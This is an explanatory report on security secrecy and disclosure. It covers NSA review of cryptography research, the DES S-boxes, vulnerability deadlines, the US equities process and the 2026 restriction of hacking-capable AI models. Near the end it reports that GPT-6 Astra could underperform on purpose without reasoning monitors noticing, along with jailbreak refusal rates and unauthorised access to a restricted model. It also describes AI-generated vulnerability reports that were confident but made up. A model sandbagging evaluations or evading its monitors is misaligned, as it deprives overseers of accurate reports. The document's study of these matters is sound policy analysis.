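A dispute over research grants then made cooperation harder. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American basic research, had been sending its cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman told *Science* that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself and thought the proposal a good one to start a grants programme with. But according to Wallerstein, Inman wrote to the NSF that the NSA had decided open publication of the probable results would harm national security.

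Adleman refused NSA money because he feared that the agency might classify his work and cut off his funds if he objected. The NSF gave him a grant in December, on condition that he report any potentially classifiable results and hold them back for up to 60 days of review. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected to the same wording in the grant for his colleague Ronald Rivest. MIT thought the condition unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The NSF agreed to new wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

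### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Meanwhile the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had brought the two sides together in a Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, Davida, and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. The chairman, Werner Baum, had been chancellor of Davida's campus when the secrecy order arrived.

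Because the members had no security clearances, Schwartz asked them to accept provisionally, on faith, that public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. In May 1980 they voted 7 to 1 to design a system of prepublication restraint and then decide whether they wanted one. Cipher Deavours, a mathematics professor who observed the meeting, complained that few of the members knew any cryptology and that some had consulted for the NSA.

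The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because it couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial instead:

1. The NSA would decide which research areas to cover, after consulting the technical societies, and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
2. It would return each manuscript promptly and explain any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
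3. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. Authors and publishers could ignore the outcome, or decline to take part at all.

Davida alone dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. In computer science, a programmer could quickly turn a published procedure into a working machine. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

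By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the new procedure. It saw a security problem in two, and everyone involved was satisfied with the solution in both cases. That is a good record, but it provides little information about authors who distrusted the NSA, because they could send their papers elsewhere. The field was also unusually easy to review because it had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year.

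The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through, especially as more people entered the field. Because its review was voluntary and ran alongside the journal's own, the agency could not demand to see such a paper or stop its publication. The arrangement depended on goodwill, which the secrecy orders and the grant dispute had already strained. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists NSA review of material for open meetings among the practices that had caused conflict with academics. Inman came to think he had worried too much. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying that he would have taken more interest in how soon the new systems could be available.

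### The secret inside DES

Researchers also distrusted the NSA because of a cipher that the government was asking everyone to use. IBM had developed the cipher after a bank asked it in the early 1970s to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. The National Bureau of Standards, which set technical standards for federal agencies, adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

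The NSA had helped with the design, though its own staff disagreed about whether it should. Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1998), an internal history the agency later declassified, records the argument for helping, which was that securing one's own communications matters more than reading the enemy's. But the NSA had also pressed IBM to shorten the secret key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight made it 256 times easier for an attacker to try them all.

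The standard described the cipher completely but didn't explain the numbers in its eight lookup tables, known as S-boxes. At a government workshop in September 1976, IBM's designer confirmed that the numbers were not random and said that random ones would have been insecure. He said IBM had worked out its design criteria independently, but some of them matched classified ones and the company had agreed not to publish them. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that one participant found no weakness in the tables but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trapdoor, a deliberate flaw known only to its maker. Most participants believed IBM, although they had no way to check its account.

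IBM was guarding against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that its team knew by 1974. DES scrambles a 64-bit block of text in 16 rounds. In each round it mixes part of the text with part of the key and feeds the result through the S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. An attacker who tries to follow one message through soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every round. Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead. DES mixes in the key by an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For two pieces of text *a* and *b* and a piece of key *k*,

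(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The key cancels out, so an attacker who knows how the two texts differ also knows how the two inputs to the S-box differ.

For some input differences, an S-box's output difference is fairly predictable. Each input difference has 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so an even table would produce each output difference twice. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives an example from the first S-box in which one output difference appears for eight of the 32 pairs. The attacker links likely differences into a predicted path through the rounds, then gets the target machine to encrypt an enormous number of message pairs. When a pair produces the predicted final difference, it has probably followed the path, and the attacker can use it to work out part of the key.

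IBM defended the cipher by making every path unlikely. Under its rules, each output difference could appear for at most eight of the 32 pairs, and it arranged the wiring so that any path passed through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. The best attacks must predict 12 rounds, and therefore at least 19 S-boxes. If each S-box prediction succeeds at most a quarter of the time, and the predictions are roughly independent, the whole path succeeds at most once in 4^19 tries, or about once in 275 billion.

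Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two cryptographers in Israel, independently worked out differential cryptanalysis from 1988 and published it in the early 1990s, including in their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993). This was much the sort of major result the NSA had feared, and it came from outside the United States. But their best attack on DES required the target machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

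Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the DES S-boxes, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, the company had kept its design criteria secret because they would have revealed the attack. The attack worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have lost the United States an advantage over other countries. Coppersmith admitted to strong opinions about DES, but he listed the criteria, so anyone could test the published S-boxes against them.

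DES users benefited from the knowledge without having it, but users of other ciphers did not. The Japanese company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, and researchers used the same ideas to break versions of it in 1988 and 1990. Secrecy had kept the attack from criminals and foreign governments for about 15 years, but also from designers who could have built in a defence. The same problem arose again in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of cryptographic weaknesses that AI had found.

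Secrecy also misled people who were trying to help. Some participants in the 1976 workshop suggested combining S-boxes from IBM, the Bureau of Standards and the IEEE, so that no single party could plant a trapdoor. But the combined tables would probably have lost the properties that resisted differential cryptanalysis, and nobody who knew this was free to say so.

The Senate committee that investigated Meyer's letter also examined DES, using classified evidence. It reported in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. Johnson concedes that the finding hardly quieted the academics. Without the design criteria, they could not tell that their worry about the key was justified but their suspicion of the S-boxes was not.

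## Software vulnerabilities: disclosure deadlines and the US equities process

Under coordinated disclosure, security researchers who find a software flaw keep it secret only while the software's maker works on a fix. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about how long that should be. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA also look for these flaws, and sometimes want to keep them secret so they can use them for spying.

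### How researchers came to set deadlines

In the early 1990s, a researcher who found a software flaw would typically report it to the vendor (the company that made the software) or to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects such reports. CERT/CC kept quiet until a fix existed, and vendors had little reason to hurry. Some researchers lost patience and began posting everything they found on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. This practice, called full disclosure, pushed vendors to act, but attackers learned the details on the same day as everyone else.

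In October 2000, CERT/CC announced on Bugtraq that, as a compromise, it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It could publish earlier or later in unusual cases, such as when attackers were already using the flaw or when fixing it meant changing an established technical standard. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected in Government Technology that attackers didn't need 45 days, though he conceded that CERT/CC would be blamed whatever it did.

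The 45-day rule still applies. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how a case runs:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor. If the vendor doesn't respond, the finder can ask CERT/CC for help.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the report, decides whether to take the case and contacts the vendor.
3. It plans to publish 45 days after it first tried to reach the vendor.
4. A week or two before publication, it shows the vendor and the finder a draft notice, with an identification number for the flaw.
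5. On the agreed date they publish advisories that explain the problem and how to fix it or reduce the risk.

A vendor can negotiate for a different disclosure date, but a finder who brings a case to CERT/CC accepts that CERT/CC makes the final decision on what appears on its site and when. In 2017, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, exempted vulnerability disclosure from its rule on intrusion software, so finders can report across borders.

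Under its *90+30 policy*, Google Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in products from Google and other companies, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw it reports. If the vendor ships a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it and then publishes the technical details. Otherwise it publishes on day 90, unless the vendor commits to shipping a fix by day 104. When attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor has seven days plus a three-day grace period.

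Project Zero adopted a deadline because Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than ten years, and many fixes took over six months or never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Under the deadline, vendors fixed 1,867 of the 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025 within 90 days or the grace period. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports, saw a similar change. It cut its own limit from 180 days to 120 based on nine years of data, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. Microsoft replied that faster isn't always better.

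The argument for fixing a flaw urgently depends on rediscovery, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw. Users would be in no danger if only the finder and the vendor knew about it, but Project Zero thinks attackers find the same flaws often enough that the fix can't wait.

The team also has an answer to the objection that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users. It says that it rarely publishes unfixed flaws, that it usually publishes only one where a real attack needs several, and that attackers skilled enough to do the rest could probably have found a flaw of their own. That was a good argument in 2019, but it depends on the remaining work requiring scarce skill. The CyberDualEval results suggest that an open-weight model can now do much of that work, given an advanced proof of concept.

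Nobody outside Google can overrule Project Zero's decisions, but most of the industry has come to accept them. I think this is largely because the team set the rule before anyone knew whose product it would affect next. It has granted only about ten exceptions in some 2,100 cases. The longest gave chip makers and others 216 days to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws.

### Reports in bulk

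In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began publicly naming the affected vendor and product about a week after reporting each vulnerability. Willis (2025) explains that a fix often has to pass from a component maker to device makers before it reaches users, and early notice lets the device makers prepare. The resulting public list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, shows that as of 3 November 2026, vendors had closed 57 of that year's reports, 54 of them within 90 days and the other three within 101. The median was 42 days.

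Another 44 reports were still within their deadlines, 33 of them with Apple. Apple had received 22 reports about its image-handling code over four days in late August and had closed eight. Six reports were overdue. Five of these were about Google's own Android and Pixel products, so the team holds its employer to the same deadline but apparently cannot get it to fix bugs faster.

These companies are rich and have security departments, but much of the world's software also depends on open-source components that a few volunteers maintain. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) recounts how the project was first flooded with AI-generated reports that were polite, confident and wrong, including one about a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. In February 2026,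 curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports.

The quality of the reports then improved while the volume stayed high, which made more work for maintainers. A plausible but false report takes little time to dismiss once a maintainer spots what was made up, whereas a technically correct one can take hours or days to assess. Many of the correct reports describe bugs that don't endanger anyone. The bugs are usually quick to fix, but the reports rarely include a fix.

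In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft filtered thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, or about 16 per project (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). If a volunteer can spare one day a week and needs a day for each report, they can handle about 13 before a 90-day deadline, so a few would still become public unfixed.

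A deadline works on a company because the company can move staff to the problem, but volunteers have no staff to move. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a similar warning from authors at the Association for Computing Machinery that many projects lack reliable funding for maintenance. Industry coalitions have begun to help, according to Poireault (2026) in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

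Giving maintainers more time is risky too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so projects need to patch and release faster. Open-source projects usually write their fixes in public, which reveals many such clues. Google Project Zero already treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026), written for the Linux company Red Hat, Fox argues that AI's speed shouldn't displace a process that depends on people and trust. That may be right about who should make the decisions, but it doesn't reduce maintainers' workload. Sending a tested fix with each report would, because whoever ran the AI would do some of the work.

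### The equities process

A government that finds a flaw and wants to use it doesn't follow any of these rules. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have at stake. The process began in 2010, but the White House didn't publish its charter until 15 November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the release as a response to demands for openness after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools.

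Under the charter, agencies are to disclose a flaw unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and a flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor knows about it.

An Equities Review Board makes the decisions. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, and from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Management and Budget. A White House official directs the process. The NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, serves as secretariat. It receives submissions, circulates them and keeps the records. It can't decide a disputed case alone, but giving it this role is odd because few agencies lose more when the government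 discloses a flaw.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| An agency submits a flaw and recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
| The NSA notifies the other agencies | One business day |
| Agencies with an interest agree or object | Five business days |
| Experts from the agencies that disagree try to reach consensus | Seven business days |
| The board decides, by majority vote if necessary | Monthly meetings, or sooner if urgent |
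| An agency that disputes the result takes it to the National Security Council process | Five business days to give notice |
| The government tells the vendor, if it has decided to disclose | Seven business days where possible |
| The board reconsiders a flaw it has kept | Every year |

The charter lists four sets of questions for the board to consider. The first set, on defense, covers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to discover the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch to outweigh what attackers could learn from it. The second covers how valuable the flaw is for spying, policing or military operations, and whether the government has another way to get the same result. The third and fourth cover the effect on relations with industry and with other countries if they learned that the government had known about the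 flaw.

The board has options between full disclosure and secrecy. It can advise certain organizations on how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, limit how the government uses the flaw, or warn allied governments in confidence.

The process has a large exception for flaws that an agency gets from a company or foreign partner under a non-disclosure agreement, which can prevent the government from disclosing them. The FBI avoided review in 2016 after it paid, reportedly about $1 million, for a way into a terrorist's iPhone. It said it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the rights to the technical details.

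The charter requires an annual report with an unclassified summary, but says only that Congress "may" receive it. A law passed in December 2019 made reporting to Congress compulsory. The first public figures, released in early 2025, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that had come up for review in earlier years, but not how many it had kept secret. An official quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said that "we have given up some really exquisite capabilities" through disclosure. Outsiders can't check whether the agencies gave up enough, and neither vendors nor users can appeal the decisions.

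### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The most damaging known case began years before the charter became public. The NSA found a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers and built an exploit, later known as EternalBlue, that could take over a machine without its user doing anything. According to The Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years. After the Shadow Brokers stole the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue on 14 April.

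WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May, combined EternalBlue with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. It spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. A researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June another attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and caused around $10 billion in damage, according to the White House.

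The White House released the charter for its equities process in November, amid concern about hacking tools the government had lost (The Washington Times, 2017). The government hasn't said publicly whether the process ever reviewed EternalBlue, so the case is more useful for testing the charter's questions than for judging the people who applied them. Several of the answers supported disclosure, because Windows was everywhere, including in American hospitals and government offices, and an attacker could do enormous damage. Others supported secrecy, because the flaw gave the NSA an exceptionally productive source of intelligence and for years there was apparently no sign that anyone else knew about it.

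An organization that takes six months to update its machines would have been safe from WannaCry if Microsoft had learned of the flaw in 2014 or 2015. Because the NSA warned Microsoft later, everybody had only 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry struck. In the NSA's defense, victims who hadn't installed this patch might not have installed an earlier one either, which explains some of the damage.

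A perfect estimate of the chance of rediscovery wouldn't have helped much either, because the Shadow Brokers stole the flaw along with a finished exploit. A board that considers only how hard a flaw is to find will miss the risk of theft, which grows with the number of flaws an agency stores in one place.

### The chance that someone else finds it

For flaws that nobody steals, the most important number is the rediscovery rate, which is how often others find the same flaw independently. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose anything from the NSA's collection.

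Let *r* be the chance that someone else finds a particular flaw in a given year. If *r* stays the same and each year is independent, the chance that someone else finds it within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*, the same formula as for repeated attempts at a test.

| Yearly rate *r* | Basis | Found within three years | Found within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND's private collection of exploits | 16% | 25% |
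| 10.8% | Reports on the Chrome browser | 29% | 44% |
| 21.9% | Reports on Android | 52% | 71% |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 88% | 97% |

The lowest rate, a median of 5.76% per year, comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of 207 exploits collected over 14 years by a private group that develops them. For each year, Ablon and Bogart excluded the underlying flaws that were already known at the start, then calculated the percentage of the rest that became public through someone else. The yearly percentages varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

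*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used bug reports instead, collecting 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Android, the Firefox browser and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. Of these, 340 (12.7%) had reports from at least two independent finders. The study also gives rates for what it describes as rediscovery within a year, the lower from Chrome and the upper from Android.

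An upper figure of about 20%, which would give 49% over three years, comes from the first version of the study by Herr and colleagues. The rediscovery rate for all the software combined peaked at 19.6% in 2016, according to that version's July 2017 abstract. In October they corrected the data because some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw twice. They also dropped an estimate of what their rates would mean for the NSA's collection of vulnerabilities, since nobody outside the agency knows what the collection contains.

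The two studies measured different things. RAND compared a professional collection, chosen for use in attacks, with what the public later found. Herr and colleagues compared people who all report to vendors. These people often look in the same places with similar tools, so their findings are more likely to overlap. The study's records also end when a patch appears, after which nobody has a reason to report the flaw again.

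RAND's own data suggest that its 5.7% may be too low for this calculation. In a separate analysis of 127 exploits, the study found that others had discovered a quarter of the flaws within about a year and a half, and estimated an average life of 6.9 years. If the risk of discovery is constant, that average implies a yearly rate of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5%, and a three-year chance of 35%, more than double the 16% in the table. The analysis left out exploits whose status was uncertain or that routine code changes had disabled, which probably raises the estimate, but the two studies are still closer than their headline numbers suggest.

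Both miss anyone who finds a flaw and keeps quiet, as a rival intelligence service would. Neither gives much support to a constant *r*, though. In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of the rediscoveries happened in the first month. A flaw that survives the first month is probably harder to find than average, so compounding 21.9% over several years exaggerates the risk. Of five serious flaws in the NSA tools leaked by the Shadow Brokers, others had already found one, though Herr and colleagues advise readers to treat this data point sceptically.

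### What AI changes

AI probably raises *r* for any flaw that a widely available model can find, because people who point the same model at the same code aren't searching independently. Stenberg lists duplicates among curl's problems and attributes them to more than one person running the same tools. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Nobody has yet published a rediscovery rate for 2026 comparable with the 2017 figures, so the 50% in the table is still a guess.

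The rate may also jump. A flaw that only an unreleased model can find may be safe until a comparable model becomes public and thousands of people can find it. Suppose *r* is 5.7% in the first year and 50% in each of the next two. The chance that someone finds the flaw within three years is 1 − 0.943 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 76%. Open-weight models have recently caught up with the best closed ones in less than a year, so a board that reviews its decisions annually could easily act too late.

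The charter doesn't mention AI, and the government doesn't appear to have published a new version since 2017. Because the charter applies to federal agencies, an AI company that uses its own model to find a software flaw has no duty to submit it and can report it directly to the vendor, as an ordinary researcher would. Once the vendor knows about the flaw, it falls outside the process.

If the company tells an agency about a flaw first, the agency may have to submit it to the equities process, where the company has no vote. The same is probably true of flaws found by government testers, such as those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates companies' models and is part of the Commerce Department, a member of the equities board. But these testers work under agreements with the developers, and if an agreement limits what the government may reveal, the exception for outside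 partners could keep the flaw from the vendor. AISI answers to the British government, whose signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has run a similar equities process. An AI developer can avoid most of this uncertainty if its testing agreements require whoever finds a flaw to tell the vendor by a set date.

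## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: developers limit their own models

An AI company that finds a software flaw with its own model can report the flaw to the vendor, as any researcher would, but it still has a model that can find thousands more. In 2026 two developers judged their own models and limited access to their hacking abilities. In April Anthropic decided that its new Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected defenders. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for users it trusted.

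### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

The first public warning about the model came by accident. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that human error and a badly configured publishing system exposed a draft blog post in which Anthropic predicted a wave of models that could exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April. The same day, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

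The most persuasive evidence came from real software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Particle News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos Preview with partner-only access under Project Glasswing* mentions a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. The model could also write working exploits with little guidance. Anthropic said it had briefed US agencies on these abilities.

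An equities board might have thought it safe to keep a bug secret if it had gone unreported for 27 years, but secrecy is no longer safe once others have a comparable model.

Anthropic attributes the hacking ability to the model's general skill with code, so removing that ability would probably have made the model worse at programming. Anthropic could have released the model with safeguards, but it didn't trust the ones it had. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release.

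### Who got the model

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

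Third-party notes on the model's system card (the developer's report on its testing), also titled *Project Glasswing*, explain that automated detectors monitor these partners for misuse but don't block their requests. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on its choice of partners, and on the partners to keep others out. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that an online chat group reached the restricted Anthropic model with the help of a contractor's access.

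Anthropic chose organizations for which a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. It estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with these organizations is efficient because one fix by Microsoft protects a huge number of users who never use the model.

By early June, after about eight weeks, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Google's Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws in more than ten years. The comparison is rough, since Project Zero tracks individual reports to vendors, while the Glasswing partners were searching their own code.

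Anthropic did not announce how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. It said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and that many partners were also using the model to write patches. Vendors took a median of 42 days to close the reports Project Zero sent them in 2026. At that speed, more than half of the flaws that Glasswing partners found after 21 April would still have been open on 2 June, and the number of reports may have slowed vendors further.

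Anthropic then invited about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries to join Glasswing. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. They included organizations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that had few members in the first group. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but the expanded Glasswing could include at most about one in a thousand of them.

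Most smaller firms don't meet the criterion of harm to 100 million people. A regional hospital can't meet it, however badly an attack would hurt its patients. The hospital benefits when Microsoft or Cisco releases a fix, but that fix doesn't protect software the hospital wrote itself or correct a network it set up badly.

The Linux Foundation was among the launch partners, but volunteers running small open-source projects had no obvious way to get access. In June Anthropic promised to give maintainers of critical projects priority in later rounds, and it began offering its vulnerability-finding tools to trusted security teams on request. Access alone could make things worse for maintainers, because projects such as curl already receive more reports than they can check. Anthropic had also promised 25 times as much in model credits as in donations to open-source security groups.

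Foreign governments had even less say. All the launch partners are American, and Anthropic named no government among them. Britain's AISI received the model for testing, but other governments presumably had to rely on what Anthropic, the software vendors or the American and British agencies chose to tell them.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI had a written rule for this situation before it had GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

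On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing its latest internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test the model.

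OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, which involved other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the use being monitored. Both measures took time or computing power that OpenAI could have used to compete with other developers.

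By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because a model may have seen those vulnerabilities in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, using far less text. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and in both it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

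The framework refers to finding exploits in "many hardened" systems, but OpenAI described expert tests on only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's outside tests on real software and hardware also gave mixed results. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the hardest tier. Whether these results meet the framework's description is open to interpretation. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which required stronger safeguards.

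OpenAI's announcements don't name the person or committee that made the finding, or describe any way for an outsider to contest it. The Dukakis Institute, which wants a registry of the capability thresholds that AI systems have crossed, complained that "Critical" was "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". It also acknowledged that the company had disclosed an unusual amount, including facts against its own interest. Outsiders could at least compare the published evidence with the published definition, but they would not have had that evidence if OpenAI had privately decided that Astra fell just short of the threshold.

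### A public model with a restricted ability

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to organizations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* reports that the public version reviews code and repairs flaws but refuses to write even a proof of concept. OpenAI therefore set its limit below the category the experts in CyberDualEval found hard to grade.

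A small group of testers, including the US government, got access to the advanced abilities first. OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, a tier for defensive work, alongside Daybreak Red, for people authorized to test a system by attacking it.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and relied on safeguards to block one use of it. In June, Anthropic thought nobody had safeguards good enough for that. Three months later, OpenAI judged that its own were, so the dispute is about how well those safeguards work.

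OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests in these tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate detectors and account monitoring have to catch the 8.5% that Astra doesn't refuse. An attacker can try again after a refusal, but each attempt gives the monitoring another chance to detect the attack.

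OpenAI reported a step backwards in the part of that monitoring that reads the model's written reasoning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately in an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This matters for cyber evaluations because they measure a model's full ability only if the model is trying. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break rules of its own accord.

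OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company expected more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. Axios reported that defenders had already been running into frequent refusals from the leading models in August.

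### The UK institute's tests

AISI tested both companies' models and published the results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate for the model on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress at that point. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, because it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers.

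A later version of Mythos Preview beat both networks, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI then needed a harder test, so it spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated network called Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's public cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Constantin explains that the network had no planted way in and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

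| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs | Median cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | $429, 42.6 hours |
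| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168, 15.4 hours |

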